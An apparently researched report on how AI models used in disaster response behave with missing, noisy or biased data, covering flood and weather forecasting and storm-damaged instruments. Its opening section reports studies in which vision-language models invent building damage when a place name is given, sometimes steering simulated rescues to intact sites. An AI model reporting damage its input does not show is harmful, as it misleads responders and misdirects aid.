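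Some newer systems let responders ask a language model about an image in plain words. Requests often name the location, which can change the answer. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai et al., 2026) tested whether 27 such models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, could tell if images from 43 disaster sites showed damaged buildings. Some images were taken before the disaster and showed only intact buildings. The researchers kept the image and question the same and changed only the sentence before the question. That sentence sometimes named a place but never mentioned a disaster.

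| Place named | Damage reported, intact buildings | Damage reported, damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The true location | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Naming the true location made the models report more damage, whether or not there was any. Adding the date of the disaster raised false alarms to 21.6%. Naming a place with no well-known disaster made the models report less damage, so they missed more real damage. A town without a well-known disaster in its past could therefore receive less help than it needs.

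The effect seems to come from what the models have learned about past disasters. It was larger for disasters they had learned more about, and in openly available models it disappeared for recent disasters they did not recognise. When the researchers added the place and date, ten of these open models still held the same information about damage in the image, but their answers shifted towards "yes".

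When the models received images of intact areas from both before and after the disaster, naming the place raised false alarms by 16.9 percentage points, about three times as much as with a single image. In a simulated rescue, the models had to send one team to either an intact site or a damaged one, and only one of the sites had a disaster-linked name. They chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had that name than when the damaged site did.

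These comparisons did not vary image quality, but a further test used images with no visual evidence of damage. Models given a place and date reported damage in 9.2% of plain grey images and 12.8% of images of random noise, compared with less than 1% without the place and date. If a model reports damage in a cloud-covered image, the place name may be the only reason.

The effect does not necessarily grow as images get worse. False alarms were less common on grey and noisy images than on clear images of intact buildings, perhaps because the models detected that there was nothing to see. Chen and colleagues did not test radar images, buildings under increasing blur or cloud, or decisions that involve a human analyst. *The Illusion of Grounding* found that blur and misleading text did more harm together than separately, which gives some reason to expect a stronger effect in partly obscured images.

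None of the safeguards tested removed the effect without a drawback. Telling the models to rely only on the image cut the effect of the place and date from 14.5 points to 3.3, but lowered detection of real damage by 21.3 points. Supplying the true share of damaged buildings left an effect of 6.6 points. Leaving out the place name does not fully solve the problem, because models can guess the location. When openly available models wrongly placed an image from a peaceful country in one affected by conflict, they reported damage in 19.3% of cases, compared with 6.9% when they placed it in another peaceful country. A place name cannot bias CLARKE in this way, because it receives only images and map outlines.

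### How much error emergency workers accept

Thomas Manzini, who helped develop CLARKE and has worked as a firefighter, believes current models are already good enough to use. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*, he says practitioners "really tolerate errors well". In planning exercises in Florida, emergency managers were willing to work with 50% accuracy if the information arrived within a day.

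The deployment gives this view some support. In the road study, responders accepted more errors if the results came sooner, and minded false alarms less than missed damage. They immediately inspected reports of damage, which could affect their route, but largely ignored roads rated as clear. When the team trained 91 practitioners to use the building model, only one question was about how it had been evaluated.

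But these habits correct only one kind of error. If responders ignore roads rated as clear, they may not discover a missed blockage until a vehicle reaches it. Users also cannot tell from a figure of 50% which errors the model makes, and nobody measured CLARKE's accuracy during the two hurricanes, so its users could not know whether it met even that standard. Manzini and his co-authors take a stricter position in their 2026 paper on the exercise, warning that supplying the maps without expert oversight could amount to negligent misrepresentation, because emergency managers expect them to be accurate.

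The acceptable error rate also depends on the decision. A crew loses some time if it goes to a road marked as blocked and finds it clear. But after Hurricane Laura, agencies used drone images instead of ground inspections, and people mislabelled the damage. This led to the demolition of repairable houses, and the agencies refused to use virtual inspections again, according to Manzini and colleagues' comparison of drone and satellite ratings.

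## Flood and weather forecasts when data feeds stop

A flood forecast can warn people before the water arrives, but forecasting systems depend on several outside data feeds, any of which may come late or stop. Some developers now train their models on incomplete data from the start. In tests, these models have often lost only a little accuracy, although most of the tests removed data at random.

### How one missing day can stop a forecast

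A river's flow depends on past weather as well as today's rain. Snow that falls in January may not melt until May, and wet soil sends more of a storm's water into the river than dry soil does. AI river models therefore often use a whole year of daily weather data to make each forecast. The usual design is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes this data one day at a time and updates a running summary called its state.

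Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to deal with missing input data* why this design handles gaps in its input poorly. Software commonly records a missing value as NaN, for "not a number", and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. One such value makes the LSTM's state NaN, and because each state depends on the one before, every later state is NaN too and the model can't produce a forecast. The missing day stays in the input for the next 365 days, so a one-day outage can block forecasts for a year.

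Using more feeds makes a complete history less likely. Google's flood forecasting system takes weather data from four providers. If each feed arrived on 99.9% of days and they failed independently, the chance of a year without gaps would be 0.999 to the power of 4 × 365, or about 23%. Unless the gaps were filled later, a model that needs a complete year of data could not make a forecast on most days.

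### Three ways to accept gaps

Gauch and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, compared three designs that can run with missing data. All three use the same kind of LSTM but prepare each day's weather data for it differently. The data came from three products that cover the United States (Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS). Each supplies the same five values: precipitation, solar radiation, minimum and maximum temperature, and vapour pressure, a measure of humidity.

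The simplest design, input replacing, replaces every missing value with zero and adds a mask with one entry per product. A small network condenses the 15 weather values and the three mask entries before passing the result to the LSTM.

The masked mean design gives each product its own small network, which turns that product's five values into an embedding. All the embeddings have the same length, and the model averages the ones from products that arrived. If Daymet fails, for example, the LSTM receives the average of the Maurer and NLDAS embeddings. Google's operational flood model uses this design.

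The earlier example with two river gauges shows why averaging helps. That model gave each gauge a weight of 0.476, which is equivalent to multiplying their average by 0.952. If gauge 1 fails and the model averages only the working gauges, it multiplies gauge 2's reading by 0.952. Its MSE is then 0.093, compared with 0.297 when the software fills the gap with 0 and 0.091 for a model refitted to gauge 2 alone. This works because both gauges measure the same thing equally well. If one were noisier, a plain average would still give it as much weight as the other.

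Attention, the third design, replaces the equal weights with weights that the model calculates. A separate network converts the mask and the river basin's fixed characteristics into a list of numbers called a query. The model compares the query with each product's embedding, gives more weight to closer matches, and takes the weighted average of the embeddings. In principle, it could learn to favour Maurer in one basin and NLDAS in another. If all the weights are equal, attention gives the same result as the masked mean.

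### Tests on 531 rivers

Gauch and colleagues tested the designs on 531 river basins in the United States. Their main score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which hydrologists use widely:

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences between the true flow and its average)

A perfect forecast scores 1. One that always predicts the river's average flow scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. They also used the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which is 1 for a perfect forecast and falls if the predicted flow has the wrong average, varies too much or too little, or correlates poorly with the true flow.

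In one test, each product had a fixed chance of being missing on any day, from 0% to 60% in steps of 10 points, and the chance was the same in training and testing. All three designs lost accuracy as more data went missing, and their NSE fell by roughly equal amounts. The masked mean usually had a slightly better KGE than the other two. With no data missing, all three were about as accurate as an ordinary model that needs complete data.

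Losing 60% of the data was less severe than it sounds because the products failed independently. All three were missing at once on only about 22% of days (0.6³). On the other 78%, the model had weather data from at least one product. A full week with no data would begin on only about one day in 46,000.

Attention brought no benefit. In nearly all basins it gave each of the three products a weight close to one third, so the model was mostly taking a plain average. Gauch and colleagues suggest that attention might do better with products of unequal quality, since these three are about equally good.

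A further test removed one or two products for the whole year of history, as if a provider had shut down. During training, each product had a 10% chance of being absent for the whole year, in addition to random missing days, though all three were never absent for the year at once. Gauch and colleagues compared the models with specialist models trained only on the remaining products.

A specialist model is trained only on the surviving products, so any advantage it has over a gap-tolerant model measures the loss from mismatch. When only one product remained, the specialists were usually more accurate, but they led the masked mean and attention by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Input replacing tended to do worst. When two products remained, the differences were probably too small to matter. One gap-tolerant model could therefore replace six specialists, one for each combination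 of surviving products. Most of the remaining loss came from missing information, and this loss was limited because every product described the same weather.

Models that tolerate gaps can also train on more data. National weather services often have better data for their own territory than any global product offers, but a model that needs complete inputs can use that data only if it is limited to that territory. Gauch and colleagues simulated this by supplying one of three weather products, NLDAS, for only 51 of 531 basins, all in the Ohio, Cumberland and Tennessee river regions. The gap-tolerant models trained on all 531 basins and, in the 51 with NLDAS, did better than a model restricted to the two products available everywhere. They did not beat a model trained on only the 51 basins with all three products, perhaps because those rivers are similar and fairly easy to predict.

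### Losing the weather forecast

Some feeds, such as weather forecasts, have no substitute. A model that predicts a river's flow ten days ahead needs a forecast of the rain over those ten days, because past weather is a poor guide to future rain. Dubey, Ghosh and Bhatia (2025), in *Physics-guided Emulators Reveal Resilience and Fragility under Operational Latencies and Outages*, measured the effect of losing the weather forecast. They built a fast model, called an emulator, that imitates the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a slower model that simulates rivers around the world with physical equations.

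The emulator reads a year of past weather and predicts the next ten days of river flow. Reconstructions of past weather arrive about five days late, satellite rainfall data arrive four hours to three months late depending on the version, and weather forecasts arrive within hours. The emulator therefore receives masks marking missing data in both the past year and the coming ten days, and it trains with the delays it would face in use. Training also penalises predictions in which rainfall, evaporation, river flow and soil water do not balance.

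The table gives median scores with and without weather forecasts. The F1 score covers high flows, meaning peaks among the top fifth of days. A predicted peak counts as correct if it is within a day of the true peak.

| Rivers | NSE, with forecasts | NSE, without | F1, with forecasts | F1, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, little human influence (395 basins) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
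| United States, mixed (5,149 basins) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| India, heavily managed (191 basins) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Dubey and colleagues write that the scores fall "only modestly". That is arguably true for high flows, where F1 fell by about 15% in each group, but it is hard to defend for the amount of water. As in the two-gauge example, subtracting the NSE from 1 gives the MSE divided by the variance of the river's flow. This error rose from 0.10 to 0.35 in the first group of US basins, a factor of 3.5, and from 0.53 to 0.75 in the mixed group, an increase of about 40%.

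Dubey and colleagues also report that the loss was smallest in the US basins and largest in India, but the NSE figures show the opposite. The Indian NSE did not fall, because even with forecasts it was only 0.13, barely better than a constant guess. However, the emulator's F1 score shows that it did lose accuracy on high flows in Indian rivers.

The fall from 0.90 may still exaggerate the loss. Weather forecasts were available only for 2016 to 2019, which left no separate test period for the version that used them. Elsewhere in the paper, an emulator given the actual weather for the ten days has a median NSE of 0.65 in one comparison and about 0.8 in another. A forecast should not be more useful than the real weather, so 0.90 is probably too high. One figure caption also gives the fall in NSE as only about 0.03. The mixed US group is somewhat better evidence, because the emulator had not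 trained on that set of rivers.

All these scores measure agreement with GloFAS's simulated flows, not with river gauge readings. Dubey and colleagues chose simulated flows because these are complete and consistent everywhere. But if GloFAS misses a flood, an emulator that also misses it still scores well. An outage could therefore affect real flood warnings more or less than the table suggests.

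Without forecasts or recent weather, accuracy fell faster after the fifth day, with losses of up to 15% to 20% compared with the first day. Much of the water that will pass a gauge tomorrow is already in the soil or upstream, and the emulator can estimate it from the past year. Flow a week from now depends more on rain that has yet to fall, so the emulator is most likely to miss events such as a storm that forms during the outage.

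### Noise in river models

Noisy values are not marked in the data, unlike missing ones, which a mask can mark. *Analyzing the Impact of High-Frequency Noise on Hydrological Runoff Modeling* (2026) proposes a warning level for noise in river records, based on how much of a record's variance comes from fast changes, such as jumps from day to day, rather than slow ones, such as the seasons. The paper reports that an LSTM's accuracy deteriorates substantially once fast changes account for more than about 30% of the variance.

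This threshold would be difficult to use as an alarm. In the unaltered records of 671 US rivers, fast changes already made up about 30% of the energy on average, because storms make rivers rise quickly. An operator would first need to know what is normal for each river. The loss of accuracy was also fairly small, with median NSE falling from 0.679 on the original data to 0.641 in the noisiest case.

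The researchers also reversed the usual order by adding noise to the training and validation data and testing on clean data. The experiment therefore measures the harm of learning from poor records, not the harm of receiving poor data in use. Random errors in the training records partly cancel over thousands of days, which may be why the loss was small.

Smoothing the noisiest records too strongly lowered the median NSE from 0.641 to 0.592. The smoothing method replaces each reading with a weighted average of that reading and the previous smoothed value, and it gives unusually high readings less weight than normal ones. At the strong setting, a high reading gets a weight of only 30%, so if the flow jumps from 1 to 10 in a day, the smoothed value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. The method therefore reduces flood peaks as well as noise. Lighter smoothing worked better, and with moderate noise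 it gave a median NSE of 0.677, close to the result for clean data.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) tested a harsher kind of error by shifting each day's rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation by 0.2 units, each in the direction calculated to increase the model's error. A shift of 0.2 millimetres of rain or 0.2 °C is well within the data's normal uncertainty. The rainfall figures, for example, typically differ from gauge readings by 1 to 2 millimetres a day.

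The study used 1,347 river basins in Germany to compare an LSTM with HBV, a conventional model that represents a basin as five connected stores of water.

| Model | Median KGE, original inputs | Median KGE, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.833 | 0.728 |
| HBV | 0.681 | 0.517 |

The LSTM lost less accuracy than HBV, and it scored higher with altered inputs than HBV did with the original ones. Both models rarely failed catastrophically. For most basins, the loss grew roughly in proportion to the size of the shift, up to the largest shift tested, 0.5 units. Dry basins tended to be more sensitive, perhaps because a little extra rain can determine whether any water reaches the river.

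Image classifiers can lose most of their accuracy under such tests, because a small change can move a picture from one category to another. A river model predicts a quantity, so a small change in the input usually changes the forecast only a little. But if an agency issues an alarm whenever the forecast passes a fixed threshold, a small change near that threshold can determine whether the alarm goes off.

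The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. An error of 0.2 millimetres a day that is always in the same direction adds up to 73 millimetres in a year, while random errors mostly cancel out. The test also can't be used to judge the effect of large errors, such as a rain gauge missing 50 millimetres during a storm.

### Weather forecasts without some satellites or stations

Flood forecasts depend on weather forecasts, which depend on observations. A weather model starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere everywhere, including places with no instruments. Most AI weather models still take their analysis from conventional physics-based systems. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that produces the analysis directly from about ten million observations over 24 hours, from satellites, weather balloons, aircraft,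 buoys and ground stations.

HealDA divides the globe into 49,152 cells. If an instrument has no reading in a cell, the software enters zeros and sets a mask to show that nothing was observed there. The test year, 2022, included gaps in the data from microwave sounders, satellite instruments that measure temperature and humidity. Some gaps lasted about a month. The model had to run without the missing data, although Gupta and colleagues suspect that the long gaps were mistakes in the data archive and not real outages.

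Errors in most variables rose by only 5% to 10% during the gaps. Some of the largest spikes were in humidity at an altitude of about three kilometres, and they coincided with long gaps in data from two sounders, MHS and ATMS. Both measure humidity, so losing them probably left few other observations to replace theirs.

Gupta and colleagues note that forecast errors roughly double each day. At that rate, a forecast that starts with a 5% to 10% larger error would be about as accurate as one made two to three hours earlier without the extra error. HealDA's usual disadvantage is larger. Over the whole year, forecasts that start from its analysis lag about 12 to 24 hours behind those that start from a conventional one.

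Besides the mask and the remaining instruments, HealDA's training data may have helped. The data covered 2000 to 2021, when the set of satellites changed, so the model had already been trained with some instruments missing. But HealDA uses only the latest 24 hours of observations, while a conventional system also uses its own previous forecast, which carries forward information from earlier observations. Gupta and colleagues therefore expect a long outage to degrade HealDA more than a conventional system.

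Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, trained Microsoft's ObsCast to handle missing data. ObsCast uses ground stations, radar, satellites and weather balloons to forecast the weather up to 18 hours ahead in the United States and Europe. During training, the researchers hid the reading at the location being estimated, randomly removed others nearby, and had the model estimate the hidden value from the remaining data.

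To test this, Zhao and colleagues excluded about 800 US stations from both the training and the inputs, then checked ObsCast's analysis at those locations. The table shows how much lower ObsCast's error was than that of RTMA, an analysis from the US weather service.

| Variable | At stations used in training | At excluded stations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Dew point | 12.9% | 2.9% |
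| Wind speed | 31.8% | 17.5% |
| Humidity | 34.5% | 31.5% |

ObsCast was still more accurate than RTMA at locations where it had no station, but it lost much of its lead in temperature, dew point and wind. The excluded stations were a random few per cent of a network that grew from about 16,000 to 23,000 stations, so nearly all of them would still have had working neighbours. The result shows that ObsCast can fill isolated gaps, but it is weaker evidence of how ObsCast would perform if a large part of the network were lost.

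### Hurricane Florence from noisy starting data

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, tested how noise in the starting data affects forecasts from FourCastNetv2, an AI weather model from NVIDIA. Florence struck the southeastern United States in September 2018. The researchers took the state of the atmosphere on 13 September, added random noise to all 73 variables at every point on the model's grid, and used the model to forecast the next 84 hours. They did this 30 times for each level of noise.

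The storm's predicted track stayed accurate with noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation. Track errors grew at noise levels of 20% and above, but even at 50% the predicted storm generally moved in the right direction. The model underestimated the storm's strength at every noise level, even with no added noise, so noise was not the main cause of that error.

The model probably tolerated the noise because each grid point had its own random error. The points are at most about 28 kilometres apart, so a hurricane several hundred kilometres wide covers hundreds of them, and the errors largely cancel, leaving the storm visible. Errors from real faults often do not cancel, because they affect neighbouring points in the same way, as when one satellite reads too warm along its whole path.

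When Lizerbram and colleagues added noise that was too high or too low on average, the forecasts turned into nonsense within a few steps. They suggest this happened because the model rescales each variable using a fixed average and spread. Outdated statistics caused a similar problem in the image networks that Schneider and colleagues corrected. But the biases tested were large. Even the smallest was 2% of a variable's average, or about 20 hectopascals everywhere on Earth for sea-level air pressure, so the result does not show that a slight calibration error would ruin a forecast.

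The researchers also started the model from random numbers. After 84 hours, its map of sea-level pressure was smooth and coherent, like a map of ordinary weather. A forecaster looking only at that map would have no reason to suspect that the starting data were meaningless. But surface pressure still looked random, and relative humidity was below 0% in places, which is physically impossible. Software could check for impossible values automatically.

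This test covered one storm and one model. The US National Hurricane Center began working with Google DeepMind in June 2025. The company's AI model, which is newer than the one tested, compared well that season with the center's official forecasts of where storms would go.

These forecasts were made for real storms from the data available at the time, including any errors and gaps. The record is therefore good evidence that AI forecasts can stay accurate in a disaster. It does not show how much missing data reduced accuracy, because there are no matching forecasts from complete data. Hurricanes are also over the ocean most of the time, where satellites can keep observing them however strong the wind is.

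### Why scattered gaps do less harm than a blackout

Accuracy losses tend to stay small when another source carries the same information and the model has learned to use it. Training with gaps reduces the mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives when a feed stops. The river models with three weather products had redundant sources and had trained with gaps. The GloFAS emulator had trained with masks, but it lost much more accuracy because no other feed carried information about future rain. Most of the forecasting models in SensorFault-Bench had related sensors to draw on but had trained on complete histories.

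When data is lost at random, a model usually still has other readings nearby. Suppose it estimates the temperature at a place from the eight nearest stations. If half of all stations fail at random, the chance of losing all eight is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, and on average four still work. If a power cut instead shuts down every station in one half of the region, 50% of the data is still missing, but most places in that half lose all eight stations.

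ObsCast's forecasts hint at what happens when a whole area's data is missing. Along the northern edge of the United States, its errors at longer lead times were substantially higher than those of the US weather service's conventional high-resolution model. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to weather entering from Canada, because ObsCast has no continuous information about conditions beyond its boundary. In the interior, ObsCast was generally as good as the weather service's model or better.

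A mask can also miss a regional failure. Several weather products may draw on the same ground stations. If those stations stop reporting, each provider might still deliver a complete file on time, with estimates filling the missing area. The mask would then mark every product as available, and a model that averages them would treat several versions of the same estimate as independent evidence. Developers could measure the effect on a river model by removing all the stations in one basin during its largest recorded floods, rebuilding the weather products without them, and calculating the error for that basin alone.

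## Why disasters make the loss larger

Researchers who study missing data usually delete readings at random, but in a disaster the missing readings often come from the places with the strongest wind or the deepest water. The remaining readings may describe conditions that were rare in the model's training data, and few people have time to check its output. These problems suggest that accuracy will fall further in a disaster than in an ordinary test, though the evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

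### Instruments that fail in the storm they measure

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. Extreme winds destroyed the island's weather radar just before the storm's centre reached land, according to the US National Hurricane Center's official report, *Hurricane Maria* (Pasch, Penny and Berg, 2018). *Hurricane Maria's devastation of Puerto Rico* gives the radar's design limit as 116 knots. Maria's strongest winds at landfall were about 135 knots.

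The storm also damaged most of the island's wind sensors, so meteorologists have no ground record of its maximum winds. One instrument on the south coast measured a sustained wind of 94 knots, which is Category 2 on the five-step hurricane scale. Pasch and colleagues used a trend in aircraft measurements to estimate a maximum of 135 knots, just short of Category 5. A model that relied only on the surviving ground stations could have badly underestimated the storm. But even an intact network might have missed the peak, because a hurricane's strongest winds cover only a small area.

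Five tide gauges in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands also went offline, and Pasch and colleagues warn that four of them may have missed the highest water. The fifth, in Fajardo, recorded water 0.7 metres above the usual high-tide line before it stopped. A temporary sensor on a dock in the same municipality recorded a peak of nearly 0.9 metres, and waves added about 0.6 metres to that. If high water or strong wind makes an instrument fail, the data are missing not at random, and filling the gap with an average or the last reading will usually give a value that is too low.

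Hurricane Helene did similar damage to river gauges in September 2024. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs these gauges, and forecasters use them to issue flood warnings. USGS (2024) reported at least 34 provisional flood records across the southeastern United States, but said floodwater, wind and debris had destroyed or damaged many gauges. Four days later, USGS (2024) estimated that the storm had damaged or flooded 10 to 20 gauges around Asheville and in upstate South Carolina alone.

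A surviving gauge can also give wrong figures. Many river gauges measure only the height of the water, and USGS converts height into flow with a rating curve, which it fits to earlier measurements of both. During Helene, the water at dozens of sites rose above the range of these curves. A flood can also reshape the riverbed. If it lowers the bed by half a metre, the same flow afterwards reaches a lower mark on the gauge, and the old curve underestimates the flow. *Monitoring Storm Tide, Flooding, and Precipitation From Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico* (Byrne, 2019) notes that the 2017 hurricanes may have altered many rivers in this way. A mask marks only missing values, so it would not flag these readings.

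River gauges held up better than wind sensors during Maria. The National Weather Service's *Major Hurricane Maria* reports that rivers reached flood stage at 53 of 65 gauges and equalled or broke records at 13. In Asheville, a gauge measured Helene's flood on the French Broad River at 7.5 metres, about half a metre above the previous record from 1916. How much a disaster disrupts measurement therefore depends heavily on the type of instrument and its location.

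### Why backup sensors fail together

Suppose three gauges on a river each fail on 2% of days. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.02³ of days, or about one day in 340 years. But if half of each gauge's failures come from storms that disable all three, they fail together on about 1% of days, or three to four days a year. A test that deletes 2% of each gauge's readings at random would look realistic because it matches the failure rate, but it would almost never remove all three readings at once.

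Power and communications outages are two common causes of shared failures. Hurricane Maria brought down all of Puerto Rico's electricity transmission lines. The next day, 1,703 of the island's 1,789 mobile-phone sites were out of service, according to US government figures in Converge Digest's *FCC* (2017). The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2017), reported that 17.1% of sites were still out on 15 December, nearly three months after the storm.

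A model running during a disaster cannot use readings that stay stored on a sensor until someone collects it. Two days before Hurricane Maria, USGS placed temporary water-level sensors at 13 sites along the coast. Two were destroyed, but the other 11 recorded the peak. Crews then had to collect the sensors, so the readings came too late to improve forecasts during the flood, though they could help researchers reconstruct it.

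Earlier damage can also make a network more fragile. Two weeks before Hurricane Maria, Hurricane Irma had cut power to 55% of Puerto Rico's people. AccuWeather reports that only 5 of the island's 22 weather stations were working when Maria made landfall, and that only one was still working three hours later. AccuWeather partly blames poor maintenance, outdated equipment and the weak power system, so Maria may not have caused all of these failures.

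When one instrument fails, forecasters may also lose their means of checking another. Some rain gauges collect water in a small bucket that tips when full, and Science News Explores' *Did Maria set another U.S. rainfall record?* explains that movement of the gauge can tip the bucket early and exaggerate the total. Forecasters normally check a suspiciously high total against radar, but Hurricane Maria had destroyed Puerto Rico's radar. Rainfall estimates for the island then depended on satellites and the remaining gauges. The National Weather Service's *Impacts of TJUA NEXRAD Outage on Quantitative Precipitation Estimates* (2017) warned users about this change because combining radar, gauges and satellites gives more accurate estimates than one source alone.

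Even a backup gauge that needs no electricity can fail in a flood, because it stands in the same river as the main gauge. One such backup is the crest-stage gauge, a simple tube that keeps a mark of the highest water level. After Helene, crews went to check three sites in eastern Tennessee where the water had risen above these gauges or destroyed them, according to USGS's *PROJECT ALERT NOTICE (TN) LMG WSC Response to post-Helene Flooding* (2024). At one site, on the Pigeon River, crews used marks left by the water to estimate a peak of 9.1 metres, compared with the previous record of 6.5 metres in 1902.

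Disasters can also keep repair crews from reaching the instruments. On the day after Helene's landfall, power cuts had closed four USGS field offices, including the one in Asheville, and the agency held back outside crews until it knew more about conditions there (USGS, *PROJECT ALERT NOTICE (GA NC SC) Hurricane Helene*, 2024). Repairs after Helene and Hurricane Milton, which followed two weeks later, also used up spare equipment (USGS, *Hurricane Equipment (Streamgage) Repair and Data Restoration*).

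A backup is more useful if a storm cannot damage it in the same way as the main system. Aircraft made 30 flights to measure Hurricane Maria, and satellites observed it throughout. Two temporary military radars later restored coverage of Puerto Rico, according to *Federal collaboration yields radar coverage for Puerto Rico, USVI* from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Distance can also protect a system. Hurricane Helene knocked out a federal climate-data centre in Asheville, but NOAA said its forecasting products were unaffected.

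### Errors at decisive moments

An error of a given size can do more damage at some moments than at others. Singh, Singh and Gaurav tested this in "Noise Magnitude Alone Does Not Explain Model Failure" (*Geophysical Research Letters*, 2026). Critical Zone News summarises the experiment in *AI Models Falter When Soil Moisture Changes Matter Most* (2026).

The researchers used hourly readings from 21 soil-monitoring stations in five countries, 16 of them in China. Their model, a Fourier neural operator, learns how one changing physical quantity relates to another. It estimated soil moisture at depths of 10, 20 and 40 centimetres from recent readings at 5 centimetres. Some hours are especially informative, such as those when rain reaches dry soil or a long drought breaks. The researchers put errors into the training data either at these critical hours or at the same number of ordinary ones,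 retrained the model and tested it on unseen data.

A constant bias was especially damaging. At the strongest level tested, it raised the error for the shallowest estimate by a median of 127.7% at critical moments, compared with 7.4% at ordinary moments. These are increases in root mean squared error, so they correspond to degradation ratios of about 5.2 and 1.15. With weaker errors, at 10% of the experiment's input scale, 64.3% of the critical cases became less accurate than a reference model, compared with 13.5% of the ordinary cases.

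These figures apply to one family of models and to errors in training data. A faulty reading that reaches a trained model during a storm doesn't change what the model has learned. The models in the experiment also trained on a reduced set of moments, while the reference model trained on 70% of the available record, so each bad reading may have had more influence than it would in a full record. The experiment is good evidence that timing can matter, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a live flood model would lose.

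Soil and rivers retain water, which is a physical reason to expect a similar effect when models are in use. *Diagnosis of model-structural errors with a sliding time-window Bayesian analysis* (2021) simulated a case in which a weather station recorded a heavy shower that never reached the nearby test site. This one-day rainfall error distorted the simulated soil moisture for about ten days. Errors of this kind occur only when it rains. The harm from a missing reading depends directly on the size of the event, which is why losing a gauge in the two-gauge model did far more harm during a flood than on average.

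Small random errors often reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. *The Muon Space GNSS-R Surface Soil Moisture Product* (2024) describes a model that estimates soil moisture from navigation-satellite signals reflected off the ground. Adding random noise to all its inputs lowered the correlation between estimated and measured moisture by less than 0.02. But the noise was mild, and an average over all the observations could hide a larger loss of accuracy in the few made after heavy rain.

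### Extreme conditions with poor data

Extreme events are rare in training data, and extreme events that coincide with instrument failures are rarer still. Suppose a model trains on ten years of daily river levels that follow a bell curve. The river would be more than three standard deviations above normal on about five of those 3,650 days. If the gauge failed at random on 2% of days, the expected number of days with both a flood and a missing reading would be 0.1, so the training data would probably contain none.

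Developers can delete readings from past floods to create more examples of gaps in gauge data, but the number of floods in the training data stays the same. If gauges failed during those floods, the record may also lack the highest water levels or contain estimates in their place. After Hurricane Helene, crews planned indirect flow measurements for more than 40 gauges, using evidence such as high-water marks to reconstruct the flow. A model later trained on this record will learn from those reconstructions.

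A model can fail in extreme conditions even when its inputs are accurate. AI weather forecasts can predict where rain will fall but underestimate its heaviest bursts, according to Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026). Sometimes the inputs don't include the damage. *Knowledge-guided machine learning for county-level corn yield prediction under drought* (2025) reports that a crop model made large errors in Iowa because of a derecho, a widespread and long-lived windstorm. The model used soil moisture to help predict the harvest, but soil moisture doesn't indicate whether wind has flattened the corn. This was not a data-quality shift, because better soil sensors would not have helped.

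To measure the combined effect of extreme conditions and poor data, researchers need to test the same model with both good and poor data, in both ordinary and extreme conditions. If poor data adds more error in extreme conditions than in ordinary ones, the two problems make each other worse. Published tests usually vary only the conditions or only the data quality, or report the two effects separately.

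*Forcing and Diagnosing Failure Modes of Fourier Neural Operators* (Shikhman, 2026) comes closer by testing both unfamiliar conditions and disturbed inputs on the type of model that Singh and colleagues used. Disturbed inputs generally did not amplify the error, although the worst cases, such as localised disturbances, remained difficult. The tests used equations from physics, not readings from a disaster, but they are a reason to doubt that poor data always makes errors much worse.

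The combined loss from missing data and unfamiliar conditions can also be smaller than the sum of the two separate losses. A decision tree predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so it cannot predict a flood higher than any it trained on. If it already underestimates a record flood by two metres with every gauge working, losing a gauge may add little error, and repairing the gauge would not fix the forecast.

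### Little time to check or retrain

Retraining a model for a new disaster usually requires correct answers, which can take weeks or months to collect. After Maria, flooded roads, collapsed bridges and fuel shortages slowed repairs to river gauges, and limited flights delayed help from the US mainland by more than a week, according to Byrne. After Helene, USGS staff expected some gauge sites to remain out of reach for at least several weeks.

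The first reference data may also be incomplete. According to USGS's *Preliminary Field Report of Landslide Hazards Following Hurricane Helene*, a mapping team had found 1,155 landslides from Helene by the time of briefings in October 2024, but the team's reviewed list in January 2025 had 2,217. A detector that found all 2,217 in October with no false alarms would have appeared to have a precision of only 52% when scored against the list available then. Retraining the detector on that list would have taught it to ignore real landslides.

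Mistakes in extreme readings can last even longer. The first version of the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Helene* (2025), published almost six months after the storm, included two faulty rainfall readings that later versions removed. One had been listed as the highest in Tennessee. A single wrong maximum could greatly affect a model trained on few examples of extreme rain, even though it hardly changes an average.

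Emergency managers cannot wait for such corrections, and those in the Florida exercises put speed ahead of accuracy. That leaves little time to label data, but some remedies need no labels. For example, updating an image network's normalisation statistics requires only new images with the same fault. The delays are well documented, but any estimate of how much accuracy models lose because nobody could retrain or check them in time is an inference.

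### Places with few instruments

The loss from one failed instrument depends on how many others measure the same thing. The formula from the two-gauge example extends to any number of gauges. If each has a noise variance of 0.1 and the developers refit the weights after a failure, the results are:

| Gauges before the failure | MSE before | MSE after losing one | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 14% |
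| 2 | 0.048 | 0.091 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.091 | 1.000 | 1,000% |

With one gauge, its failure leaves the model with nothing but the river's average level. With eight, the same failure is barely noticeable.

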